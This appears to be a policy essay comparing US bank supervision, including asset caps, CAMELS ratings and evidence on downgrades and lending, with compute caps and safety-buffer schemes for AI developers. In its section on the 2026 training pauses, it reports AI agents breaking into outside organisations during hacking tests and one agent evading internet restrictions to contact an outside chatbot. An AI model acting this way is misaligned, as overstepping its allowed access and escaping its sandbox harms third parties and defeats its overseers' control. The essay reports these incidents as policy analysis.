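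The OCC capped the total assets of TD's two US banks in October 2024, at their combined size of about $434 billion. TD, a Canadian group, had pleaded guilty in the United States to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion. If the banks miss their deadlines for fixing the problems, the OCC can order them to shrink by up to 7 percent, or about $30 billion. TD sold or ran off some US loans to make room under the cap for lending to its main customers. The cap did not apply to the rest of the group, which held more than two-thirds of its assets.

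Officials chose to impose both caps by order, and neither followed automatically from a rating. Most of the large institutions that were not well managed at the end of 2024 were under no public cap.

Both banks were also profitable and well capitalised when supervisors acted. Opponents of the August 2026 rule on unsafe practices worried about such cases. In some of the 36 comments in OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), they warned that banks might improve their financial results at the expense of their controls. The agencies replied that they expected banks to operate prudently and would deal with any material financial risk. TD's case would still qualify for an order, because violations of law are a separate ground. Supervisors would find it harder to cap the assets of a bank that had weak controls but had broken no law.

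### Regulation that depends on compute

A compute cap would bar a developer from using more than a set amount of compute until it had corrected its problems. No government is known to have imposed such a cap on a developer because of a poor record.

Governments use compute to decide which models deserve attention. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until the government revoked it in January 2025. Compute thresholds are attractive because officials can know the size of a run before it starts, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only after training. But a developer that accepts the added scrutiny can keep growing.

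*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes adding to these rules in steps. Developers would first notify the government of a large run. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear operators prepare. Eventually they might need approval before starting. A company that refused to take part could not accumulate the many advanced chips that such runs need.

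That sanction comes close to a compute cap, but it is all or nothing. Grading developers could make it gradual, with smaller compute allowances for worse grades. Belfield assumes that AI progress will keep depending on more compute, and he concedes that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken his argument.

### What to cap

Officials could limit a developer's largest training run, its total research compute in a year, or the growth from one run to the next.

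| Cap on | Nearest bank rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single run | Limit on the size of one loan | Leaves many smaller runs free |
| Research compute in a year | Asset cap | Also squeezes safety research |
| Growth from run to run | Quarterly freeze under prompt corrective action | Frequent runs can add up to fast growth |

The largest training run is the easiest to check because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. But developers now get much of a model's ability from further training after the main run and from letting it compute for longer on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan's doubts about counting compute apply here too.

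A cap on yearly research compute is harder to get around because every experiment counts towards it. It would need company-wide records, including those for rented chips.

A limit on growth suits a developer with a grade of 3, because it slows the developer without stopping it. If the developer's largest run so far used 10^26 FLOP, officials might allow 2 × 10^26 for the next run, so that inspectors never face a very large jump. The limit would also have to cover growth over a set period, because a developer that doubled its compute with each of five runs in a year would end the year using 32 times as much per run. A developer that expected a poor grade could also rush through one enormous run to raise the baseline for its limit. Prompt corrective action makes this harder for banks by using average assets over a quarter, and a regulator could similarly average a developer's last few runs.

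### What a hardware cap leaves free

Developers also improve their models by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware. Effective compute counts both:

effective compute = hardware compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose that the hardware compute used for the largest runs grows by a factor of 5 each year and algorithms improve by a factor of 3 to 6. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated annual growth of 4 to 5 times for hardware and about 3 times for algorithms, so the upper figure of 6 allows for faster algorithmic progress than it estimated. The table compares a developer that faces no cap with one whose hardware is frozen by officials.

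| | No cap | Hardware frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute after one year | 15 to 30 times | 3 to 6 times |
| After two years | 225 to 900 times | 9 to 36 times |

The developer with frozen hardware slows down a great deal but does not stop. If *a* is the yearly improvement in algorithms, the share of growth that the cap removes, measured on a logarithmic scale, is

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln *a*)

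This is 59 percent when *a* is 3 and 47 percent when *a* is 6. The capped developer needs about 30 months in the first case and 23 in the second to make the gain an uncapped rival makes in 12.

To keep effective compute constant, officials would have to cut the hardware allowance every year by the same factor by which algorithms improved. An allowance of 10^26 FLOP would fall to between 1.7 × 10^25 and 3.3 × 10^25 after one year. Officials would also have to measure that improvement, which depends on methods that developers keep secret.

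The example assumes that algorithms improve at the same pace whatever officials cap. This is roughly plausible for a cap on the largest run, though such a cap might speed up algorithmic progress by freeing chips for experiments. A cap on yearly research compute would probably also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. That is the best reason to prefer a cap on research compute, despite the extra record-keeping.

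### Mehta's safety buffers

Bank regulators require more capital for riskier assets, and Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, applies the same idea to models that developers use internally. The riskier the deployment, the more testing and the tighter the controls it would need. Three measures set the requirement, and the first is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), an estimate of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

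ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect. A and R each range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level seen in the industry.

In Mehta's worked example, a company uses a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a research assistant. With A at 0.70 and R at 0.15, its ECAR is 3.15 × 10^25. The company has disclosed little about what the model can access, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. Regulators would use these upper figures, and the resulting ECAR of 6.4 × 10^25 would put the model above an illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier. A company that hid details would therefore face tighter controls.

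The next measure is the number of hours experts have spent attacking the model to find its faults. An hour counts for less if the testers are not independent or have limited access.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
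| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours in this example, so the company is 412 short. Its own team would need about 1,370 more hours to close the gap, but the national institute would need only 412 if the company gave it full access. The last measure, the Alignment Robustness Score, rates how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The model scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75.

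The company would then have to isolate the model from most of its network, stop it from changing production software, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. It could still train a larger model, because Mehta's scheme limits what a company does with a model and does not cap training compute. The scheme is not based on the company's conduct as such either, although the largest developers would face stricter requirements because of their size.

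Because C is effective compute, the scheme accounts for better algorithms, which a hardware cap misses. But A and R depend on the rest of the industry. If rivals built more autonomous models, a model's A and ECAR would fall even though it had become no safer. Mehta accepts that companies would try to game the measures, as banks have done with their risk calculations. He proposes outside audits and standard tables for assigning the factors. He also concedes that his measures are "estimates layered on estimates", with no balance sheet to check them against. They would need trials before officials could rely on them to set limits.

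### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through scored attempts at tasks. The two-week pause covered training that prepared its latest models for deployment, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

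After its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. It described the pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

In September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models involving tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had better safeguards.

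These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can survive halting important training at short notice, but weaker evidence that it could survive a compute cap. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and most of the pauses whose length is known lasted weeks, while Wells Fargo's cap lasted years. The companies also stopped only particular kinds of training, so they could still use their chips for other work. An official order might do better to take the same approach, for example by suspending training with internet access until the developer had repaired its controls. Inspectors would then need to read logs, because counting FLOP would not reveal a breach.

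Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models improve, previously committed the company to stop development if those safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 replaced this commitment with published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Months later it paused some training after its own incidents, so the change did not rule out short, partial stops. But a company that expects its rivals to continue has good reason not to promise longer or broader ones.

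### Objections to a compute cap

One objection to compute caps is that rivals would pull ahead, and Anthropic's decision shows how seriously developers take it. The objection is stronger for AI than for banking. JPMorgan Chase gained 58 percent on Wells Fargo in seven years, but a rival that started level with a capped developer and increased its hardware fivefold each year would have 5 times as much after one year and 25 times as much after two. Wells Fargo's lost business mostly went to other banks under the same supervisors, whereas a capped developer's might go to a less careful company, or to one in a country that the regulator cannot reach.

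A domestic regulator could partly address this by grading every frontier developer, so that a careless rival would face its own cap. It could also allow a capped developer some growth. If that developer could double its hardware compute each year, its rival would be 2.5 times ahead after a year. To deal with foreign rivals, Belfield suggests denying advanced chips to countries without adequate regulation, but this would not stop a country that made its own. A cap is easiest to justify when it applies to one badly run company among several well-run competitors, and hardest when it applies to a careful leader with a small lead over foreign rivals.

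Developers could evade a compute cap by hiding or renting compute, but a frontier training run is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI training, manages roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,000 of them for 90 days. Newer chips would reduce that number, but it would still be large. Belfield proposes that data centres report how their chips are used. An auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, which would answer late if they were busy with an undeclared run. This method detects whether a chip is busy, but not what it is computing.

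Renting chips is a bigger problem for a compute cap, because a developer could spread its work among several cloud companies or use a partner's chips. TD's asset cap had a similar gap, since it covered only two US banks in the group. A compute cap would have to cover everything the developer and its affiliates ran, wherever the chips were, and cloud companies would have to report their largest customers' use.

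**A cap may reduce safety work.** Safety researchers also need compute, and a company under a yearly cap might cut their share first to protect its next product. The regulator could let a developer exceed the cap for safety work, much as the Federal Reserve let Wells Fargo exceed its asset cap for pandemic loans. But the developer would be tempted to label other work as safety work, and the two can overlap, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. Officials could limit the exemption to testing existing models and fixing the faults that led to the cap, and check the developer's logs. A cap on only the largest training run would avoid most of this problem, since few safety experiments are that big.

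**The tests for lifting a cap are vague.** Wells Fargo had to convince the Federal Reserve that its board and risk controls had improved, which took years longer than the bank had hoped. A developer told to improve its "safety culture" could wait just as long while its rivals grew fivefold each year. The OCC's new manual is a better model in this respect. Examiners mark each requirement of an order as met or not met, and first check progress within 90 days of accepting the bank's plan, or within 120 days of the order if it requires no plan. The OCC ends the order once the bank has met its essential requirements, even if minor ones remain unmet.

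An order might require a developer with poor security to withstand a 30-day attempt by outside experts to steal a copy of its model. The test is clear, but the company might prepare for that team and neglect everything else. The regulator could limit this risk by changing the testers and their methods each time, and by keeping the order's other requirements in force after lifting the cap, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo in June 2025.

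## What a downgrade does to a bank

When examiners downgrade a bank from 2 to 3, the bank faces several consequences at about the same time, including a higher insurance premium and lost permissions. Economists have found that downgraded banks then lend less than other banks, but they disagree about how much of the difference the downgrade causes.

### A bank that was already getting worse

A bank whose borrowers have stopped repaying will usually cut its lending whatever rating it receives, because losses reduce its capital and its managers become cautious. Examiners will also tend to downgrade it. Anyone who simply compares it with a healthy bank will blame the downgrade for a decline in lending that had already begun. Economists call this an identification problem, because the same figures are consistent with more than one cause.

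Suppose healthy banks increase their loans by 6 percent in a year while downgraded banks cut theirs by 2 percent, a gap of 8 points. If the downgraded banks would have increased their loans by 1 percent with their old ratings, the downgrades account for only 3 of the 8 points. Nobody can observe that 1 percent, so researchers have to estimate it from other banks.

Adjusting for a bank's published accounts is of limited help, because examiners often know things that the accounts leave out. In *Supervising failing banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner used confidential records of more than 200,000 US examinations to study how banks' accounts change afterward. Banks that went on to survive had a 3 percent chance of lowering their reported equity in the quarter after an examination, compared with 30 percent for banks within a year of failure. Among banks that failed after 2007, equity fell by about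 9 percentage points of assets over their last five years, and about 4 of those points appeared only when the banks corrected reports they had already filed. A researcher who adjusts for reported capital may therefore be using a figure that examiners already know is too high.

### The same pattern with two explanations

The broadest estimate comes from *Does bank supervision impact bank loan growth?* (Kupiec, Lee and Rosenfeld, 2017), which found that a poor rating had a large negative effect on loan growth. The study uses more than 381,000 quarterly observations of US banks from 1994 to 2011. Its fixed-effects method compares each bank with itself at other times, so a bank that always grows slowly does not distort the result. The estimate also controls for loan demand, monetary policy, the bank's capital and liquidity, and any cut in lending that managers would have chosen because old loans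 were going bad.

Kiser, Prager and Scott (2012), in *Supervisor Ratings and the Contraction of Bank Lending to Small Businesses*, studied banks with up to $5 billion in assets between 2007 and 2010. They found that loans to small businesses grew significantly more slowly at downgraded banks than at banks that kept healthy ratings, even after adjusting for the condition of the banks' balance sheets. They attributed the gap mainly to weaknesses that the balance sheets did not fully reveal, rather than to the downgrade or the supervision that came with it.

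Both findings could be right. Banks had many hidden losses during the crisis, so hidden weakness would explain more of the gap then than over a period that included a long boom. Still, the crisis result is a good reason to doubt the larger claim. Comparing a bank with itself over time controls for its permanent features, but not for a problem that examiners discovered in the same quarter they lowered the rating. If the loan figures Kupiec and colleagues used were too optimistic, bad loans caused some of the effect they attributed to the rating.

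*Did U.S. Bank Supervisors Get Tougher During the Credit Crunch?* (Berger, Kyle and Scalise, 2000) found modest evidence that supervisors as a whole became tougher between 1989 and 1992 and easier from 1993 to 1998. The changes in toughness altered the classification of 1 percent or less of loans and the ratings of about 3 percent of banks, and had a small effect on lending. The effect on each downgraded bank could still have been large, since few banks' ratings changed.

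### Strict examiners by accident of the calendar

Correia, Luck and Verner addressed the identification problem by using the fact that federal and state examiners alternate at many healthy state-chartered banks. Federal examiners tend to give the same bank a worse rating than state examiners do. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some of these banks were due for a federal examination and others for a state one. The order had been set before the crisis and was unrelated to the quality of a bank's loans.

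Some banks got a federal examination out of turn because they were in trouble. To keep those cases from distorting the comparison, the researchers used the schedule to predict which banks would face a federal examination in the 18 months after Lehman's failure, and estimated the effects from that prediction. The sample was about 3,600 banks, all with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 1 or 2 before the crisis.

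| Outcome, late 2008 to the end of 2013 | Sample average | Effect of an early federal examination |
|---|---|---|
| Composite rating | 2.05 | 0.22 worse |
| Chance of a rating of 3 or worse | 21% | 9.5 points higher |
| Chance of a public enforcement action | 18% | 5.7 points higher |
| Total dividends, as a share of 2008 assets | 11% | 1.4 points lower |
| Growth in loans | 14% | 5.8 points lower |
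| Chance of failure | 3.4% | 3.2 points higher |

Strict supervision made banks more likely to fail. Supervisors normally decide when a bank closes, and strict ones made banks admit losses that lenient ones let pass. Among the 116 banks in the sample that failed, those with strict examiners closed about 14 months earlier. The average failure cost the FDIC 22 percent of the bank's assets. Strict supervision reduced that cost by about 9 percentage points, though this estimate is imprecise because so few banks failed.

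Strict examiners reduced the FDIC's cost per failed bank but also produced more failures, so the total cost could still be higher. Suppose that 2 in 100 leniently examined banks fail and each costs the FDIC 29 percent of its assets, while 5 in 100 strictly examined banks of the same size fail at a cost of 20 percent. The lenient group costs the fund 0.58 percent of its total assets and the strict group 1 percent. Leniency would still cost more if the banks it spared had failed later at greater expense. But few US banks failed in the years after 2013, so some of the spared banks probably recovered or found a buyer, perhaps only because property prices rose again.

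Lending seems to have recovered too. By the end of 2018, the gap in loan growth since 2008 had shrunk from 5.8 points to about half a point. The margin of error on the 2018 estimate runs from roughly 6 points below zero to 5 points above, so a gap as large as the original is still possible. The estimate also covers about 540 fewer banks than the one for 2013, presumably because more banks had closed or merged by then.

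This is the best available evidence that supervision itself changes what a weak bank does. But the calendar assigned banks a strict examiner, who did more than give worse ratings. If the extra ratings of 3 or worse had caused the whole loss of lending, each bank that got one because of a strict examiner would have had to grow its loans by about 60 percentage points less (5.8 divided by 0.095). Its loans would have shrunk by almost half while the average bank's grew by 14 percent, which is hard to believe. Strict examiners must also have restrained banks in other ways, for instance by making them write off loans while leaving their rating at 2. The sample is small banks in a property crash, so the effects may differ in size at large banks or in ordinary years.

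### Problem banks under formal orders

Curry, O'Keefe and colleagues (1999), in *Financially Distressed Banks*, came closer to separating the effect of a downgrade from that of the action that often follows it. They studied FDIC-supervised banks from 1978 to 1998 and compared banks rated 4 only with each other, so every bank in the comparison was already weak. Their main measure was the loan-loss provision, the money a bank sets aside from its income to cover expected loan losses. The table gives the extra provision in the quarter of a downgrade or formal action, as an annual rate in percentage points of the bank's assets.

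| Event in the quarter | 1978–85 | 1985–90 | 1990–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal enforcement action | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Downgrade to 4, with no formal action in the period | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Banks set aside much more money for loan losses after a downgrade, with or without a formal action. Formal actions raised these provisions further in the first two periods but not in the last. The rating itself may not have caused the increase, because examiners who have just gone through a bank's loan files and given it a 4 may also have told it to raise its provisions whatever the grade. In the two periods up to 1990, dividends were lower in the year after a formal action, by 0.08 to 0.09 percent of assets. A downgrade without an action had no such effect. The order itself does seem to have reduced dividends, probably because directors decide on them and an order can bind directors.

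Neither event significantly changed the growth of the bank's assets, possibly because the typical bank's growth had already begun to slow within the year before examiners intervened. The events also had little effect on how much new money investors put in, since they were reluctant to buy shares in a bank rated 4.

Examiners are more likely to take formal action against the worst of the banks rated 4, so Curry and colleagues also ran a two-step test, estimating each bank's odds of receiving an action and then allowing for those odds. The odds had no significant effect on provisions or on loans written off, so they suggested that this selection was not a serious problem in their main results. A sceptic can read the same result as a sign that the banks' condition, rather than the formal action, explains much of the main results.

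Of 1,212 banks rated 4 that received a formal action, 39 percent had a better rating two years later and 17 percent had failed. There is no comparison group of similar banks that received no action, so the improvements cannot be credited to the actions. The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* found that banks in the 1980s generally did not take more risk after supervisors identified their problems. Supervisors may have restrained these banks, or the banks may have lacked the money to take more risk.

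### Quicker recoveries after 1991

If the threat of consequences pushes managers to repair their banks, downgraded banks should recover faster when the consequences get stronger. Congress strengthened them in 1991 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act (FDICIA), which required regular examinations and prompt corrective action. *Evidence of Improved Monitoring and Insolvency Resolution after FDICIA* (Kane, Bennett and Oshinsky, 2008) compared rating changes from 1984 to 1991 with those from 1992 to 2003.

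Among 3-rated banks with less than $250 million in assets, the share upgraded to a 2 within 18 months rose from 35 to 50 percent during economic growth and from 29 to 39 percent during recessions. Kane and colleagues separated the two because a strong economy improves banks' condition without any help from supervisors. They also compared states with similar income growth and found the same improvement for small banks even where incomes were growing slowly.

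The faster recoveries in the later period cannot be attributed to any one reform, because that period brought both risk-based insurance premiums and more examinations. Quicker return visits alone would get a repaired bank upgraded sooner. Examiners could also have become more generous with upgrades after the crisis ended. The percentages leave out banks that examiners had not revisited, which made up 20 percent of the small banks rated 3 in the earlier period but under 8 percent in the later one.

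Even after 1991, a wrong downgrade could last. In periods of growth, 39 percent of the small banks rated 3 that examiners revisited within 18 months were still rated 3.

### Why nobody knows which consequence works

Nearly every study measures the combined effect of a downgrade's consequences. To isolate one consequence, a researcher would need banks for which a downgrade has all the usual consequences except that one, and the current rules create such banks.

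| Consequence of a fall from 2 to 3 | Banks it would not affect |
|---|---|
| Higher minimum insurance premium | Small banks whose formula rate stays above the minimum for a 3 |
| Loss of the 18-month examination interval | Banks above the size limit for that interval |
| Loss of financial holding company powers | Banks whose parent never had those powers |
| Published enforcement order | Banks that sign a confidential agreement instead |

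Comparing these banks with similar ones that do feel the consequence would help show its separate effect. The differences might be small, since a bank that escapes the higher minimum premium saves little compared with what it loses on bad loans. Size complicates the comparison for examinations, and banks that already pay a high premium because of their finances differ from banks that pay the minimum. Because ratings are secret, only researchers whom the agencies allow to see them could do this work. Many of the studies described here had authors at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, who had access to the ratings but were also assessing their own employers.

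Enforcement actions are the easiest consequence to study separately because the agencies publish the formal ones. In *The real effects of regulatory enforcement actions*, Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues (2013) compared US counties before and after severe actions against local banks, controlling for changes in loan demand. They found that the actions significantly reduced local economic growth, harming people who had no part in running the bank.

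### Less risk or less credit

A fall in lending after a downgrade can be what supervisors want. A weak bank may keep lending to a failing customer to avoid recording the loss, a practice called evergreening. If strict examiners stop this, total lending falls without the loss of any worthwhile loans. But if a bank short of capital turns away a sound bakery, the refusal harms the bakery without making anyone safer.

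Correia, Luck and Verner thought strict examiners reduced both evergreening and lending to sound borrowers. The examiners forced banks to recognise losses, which fits less evergreening. Lending to businesses also fell by 6.5 points, even though fewer business loans than property loans were going bad. Strictly examined banks also cut about 3 percent of their branches and 2 percent of their staff, and closing a branch tends to make it harder for people nearby to borrow.

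Studies of individual loans make the optimistic reading more persuasive. In *Bank Supervision and Corporate Credit Supply*, Ivanov and Wang (2024) used the nearly random assignment of federal examiners to large loans shared by several banks. These examiners grade the loan, not the bank. The banks committed less credit after a poor grade, and cut it most when they had little incentive to check the borrower themselves or when the examiner knew more than they did. Carlo Altavilla and colleagues, cited by Correia and colleagues, found in European loan records that supervision reduced lending to risky firms and increased it to firms without overdue loans.

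The loss of credit still affects firms unevenly. Ivanov and Wang found that large public companies could replace the lost credit by raising money from investors. Smaller private firms used up their cash, then invested less and sold less. Some of these firms may have been bad risks, but a harsh examiner would have had the same effect on a creditworthy firm.

Whether stricter supervision is worth the reduction in lending depends partly on timing. In a boom, sound borrowers can turn to other banks, and strictness mainly stops bad loans before they grow. In a crisis, every bank is cutting back, and strictness can deepen the downturn. But a crisis is also when supervisors learn most about hidden losses and when delay costs the insurance fund most. Correia and colleagues could not say whether US supervision was too strict or too lenient overall.

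A mistaken downgrade does harm without the benefit, and it is much harder to notice than a mistaken good rating. If examiners give a 2 to a bank that collapses, everyone finds out. A sound bank wrongly rated 3 survives, but so does a weak bank that reformed because of its 3, so survival doesn't show whether the rating was right. Complaints don't show it either, because the bank would complain in both cases. Alternating between state and federal examiners offers a rare check. In about 9 or 10 of every 100 banks, an early federal examination changed whether the bank had a rating of 3 or worse. Either the federal examiners were too harsh with some of these banks or the state examiners were too lenient, but the experiment cannot show which.

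If a regulator wrongly downgraded an AI developer under a hypothetical grading scheme, the developer would release fewer new models or restrict access to them. Large customers could often switch to a rival, as public companies replaced the bank loans they lost. Small firms that had built products around the developer's model would have more trouble, as would people waiting for something the delayed model did better, such as finding security flaws in hospital software. Rivals would gain, so they would have a reason to support the downgrade. If no accident followed, the regulator could claim that its restrictions had worked, and the developer could claim that there had never been any danger. One check would be to have a second team grade the developer without seeing the first grade, and to test whether the alleged faults were real, for example by trying to steal a model from a company marked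 down for security. With only a handful of developers, researchers could not average over many cases as they can with 3,600 banks, so each disputed grade would have to be argued on its own facts.

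## What high stakes do to the rating

The penalties that lawmakers have attached to bank ratings may have made the ratings a worse measure. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. Applied to bank ratings, the argument runs as follows:

1. The law makes the step from 2 to 3 costly.
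2. Banks therefore work to keep their 2, sometimes in ways that don't make them safer.
3. Examiners know what a 3 will cost, so they hesitate to give one, and banks contest it when they do.
4. Supervisors therefore learn less from the rating than they would if nothing depended on it.

The evidence for the first claim is strong, but it gets weaker further down the list.

### The cost of one step

A bank whose condition slips from a strong 2 to a weak 2 loses almost nothing. If it slips slightly further, to a 3, it may within a few weeks lose its well managed status, its 18-month examination interval and most of its chances of a merger. Economists call such a jump in losses a notch, and firms just on the good side of a notch have the most reason to avoid crossing it. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, complains that ratings, once an internal tool for supervisors, now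 have binding legal and financial consequences.

The size of the jump depends on the bank. A small lender with no plans to expand might pay only an extra $1.5 million a year in premiums, while a group that relies on acquisitions could have to abandon its whole strategy.

Penalties for poor ratings are meant to make banks repair their faults, but banks can instead improve only what examiners see. The FFIEC warned in its May 2026 Federal Register notice that managers may neglect risk controls that do not affect their ratings. That warning is a prediction, and few studies document banks doing so.

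### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured and that most deposits came from technology companies backed by the same kind of investors. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

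The Federal Reserve published its own *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* seven weeks later. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, led the review, which gives this sequence:

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Made six findings about liquidity, but kept the liquidity grade satisfactory |
| May 2022 | Made three findings about the board, risk management and internal audit |
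| August 2022 | Lowered the management grade to 3, which ended the group's well managed status, and began drafting an informal agreement |
| November 2022 | Made a finding about interest rate risk and planned to lower that grade too |
| March 2023 | Had finished neither the agreement nor the second downgrade when the bank failed |

Supervisors downgraded the bank's management less than seven months before it collapsed, and its grades for the two risks that caused the collapse were still satisfactory on the day it closed.

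There is also some evidence that the bank managed to a measure. Barr's review found that when its models showed too much interest rate risk, the bank changed their assumptions, and when it failed its own liquidity stress tests, it switched to easier ones. But these limits were internal, so the episode shows how managers may respond to an unfavorable result, not what they do to protect a CAMELS rating.

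### Why the supervisors were slow

Staff told Barr's review that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion. A second review, by the consultancy Starling, reached a similar result in September 2026. Supervisors knew or should have known of Silicon Valley Bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, and some believed it was safer not to act unless they were certain they were right, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026).

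The two reviews disagree about the cause. Barr partly blamed a softer approach to supervision after 2018, under his predecessor, Randal Quarles. Starling cleared both the 2018 changes and Quarles. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had already objected to Starling's links to Quarles, said the review rewrote history. Starling's first report mainly assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, as Campbell reported in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026).

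Starling's second report, which is more favorable to supervisors, concludes that they took substantial action but failed to solve the problems, and blames the division of authority between the Federal Reserve Board and the regional Reserve Banks (EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026)). None of these findings is that examiners held back because a 3 would harm the bank. Fear of being wrong is a closely related explanation, since a mistake matters more when it blocks a merger, but unclear authority would slow a downgrade even if the downgrade had no consequences.

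There is better evidence that high stakes do not make examiners hesitate to give poor grades. Most large institutions were not rated well managed at the end of 2024, so examiners were evidently willing to give poor grades to the firms that had most to lose. Banks also seldom contest their grades formally. Law professor Julie Andersen Hill found in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015) that few used the agencies' appeal procedures. They may argue their case before the examiners finish, or fear annoying examiners who will return the next year.

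### What hesitation would do to the grades

Suppose that an examiner believes with probability *p* that a bank deserves a 3. Let *H* be the harm of wrongly leaving it at 2 and *K* the harm of wrongly lowering it. A downgrade is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*, which means when

*p* > K / (K + H)

If a missed downgrade does three times as much harm as a mistaken one, the examiner should downgrade a bank once they are 25 percent confident that it deserves a 3. If new penalties make a mistaken downgrade three times as harmful as a missed one, the threshold rises to 75 percent. The table applies both thresholds to 100 banks near the line between a 2 and a 3, half of which deserve a 3, with the examiners' confidence spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent.

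| Confidence required | Banks left at 2 | Of these, deserve a 3 | Banks given a 3 | Of these, deserve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 3 | 75 | 47 |
| 75% | 75 | 28 | 25 | 22 |

Higher stakes make a rating of 3 more reliable and a rating of 2 much less reliable. Supervisors therefore learn more about the few banks they downgrade but less about the many they don't, and the next Silicon Valley Bank is likely to be in the larger group.

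Nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened. The notice cites research by Correia and colleagues (2025) finding that ratings were more informative about failure than balance sheets alone, so the stakes have not made them useless. Many banks that failed in the 1980s had good ratings, so ratings were also imperfect when less depended on them.

A recent change in the law makes it possible to test this argument. Since September 2026, healthy banks with between $3 billion and $6 billion in assets have qualified for an 18-month examination interval, which they would lose if they were rated 3. If the argument is right, examiners should begin to give these banks slightly fewer 3s than similar banks above $6 billion, and a 2 should predict their later losses slightly less well. Researchers with access to the ratings could check this in a few years, although the effect of losing one privilege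 may be too small to detect.

### The argument about the management grade

Banks object most to the management component of CAMELS. The Bank Policy Institute calls it uniquely subjective and says that a bank can get an unsatisfactory grade for disobeying examiners about how to run its business, no matter how strong its finances are. A 3 for management alone ends a bank's well managed status, so an examiner's opinion can have the effect of a legal penalty. The institute represents the firms that these downgrades hurt, but the agencies' own finding that management has been the most influential component gives its complaint some weight.

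It also says that the other five grades already cover the quality of management. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, calls this "double counting", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026). If examiners find careless lending and lower only the asset quality grade by one, the weighted average in a small bank's premium formula worsens by 0.20. If they also lower the management grade by one for the same fault, it worsens by a total of 0.45.

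Clifford Rossi argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (2026) that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future trouble, because bad management shows up before losses do. The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports him, since examiners marked down its management while its other grades still looked respectable.

Defenders of attaching consequences to ratings can point to the same bank. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. A finding by itself carries no penalty, and the bank left many unresolved. But losing its well managed status in August 2022 did not save it, because that penalty mainly limits acquisitions and the danger was in securities the bank already owned.

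Stephen Scott, the founder of Starling, takes a middle position in *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management* (2026). He wants regulators and banks to agree on what counts as evidence of good management and on some metrics for it. Agreed evidence would make a grade harder to dispute, but banks would also know in advance what to make look good for examiners.

### Changing what earns a 3

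The FFIEC's proposal of May 2026 would leave the penalties alone and make a 3 harder to get. As a rule, weak controls would no longer earn a bank a 3 for management unless they produced "material financial risk". The Federal Register notice contains several other changes:

- Examiners would no longer give management special consideration when they set the composite.
- They would stop grading managers on succession planning or on how they respond to auditors and supervisors.
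- Weak risk management that had not yet hurt a bank's finances or created a material financial risk could not by itself justify a composite of 4.
- Reviews of specialised subjects, such as money laundering controls, would count only if they revealed a material financial risk or significant noncompliance.
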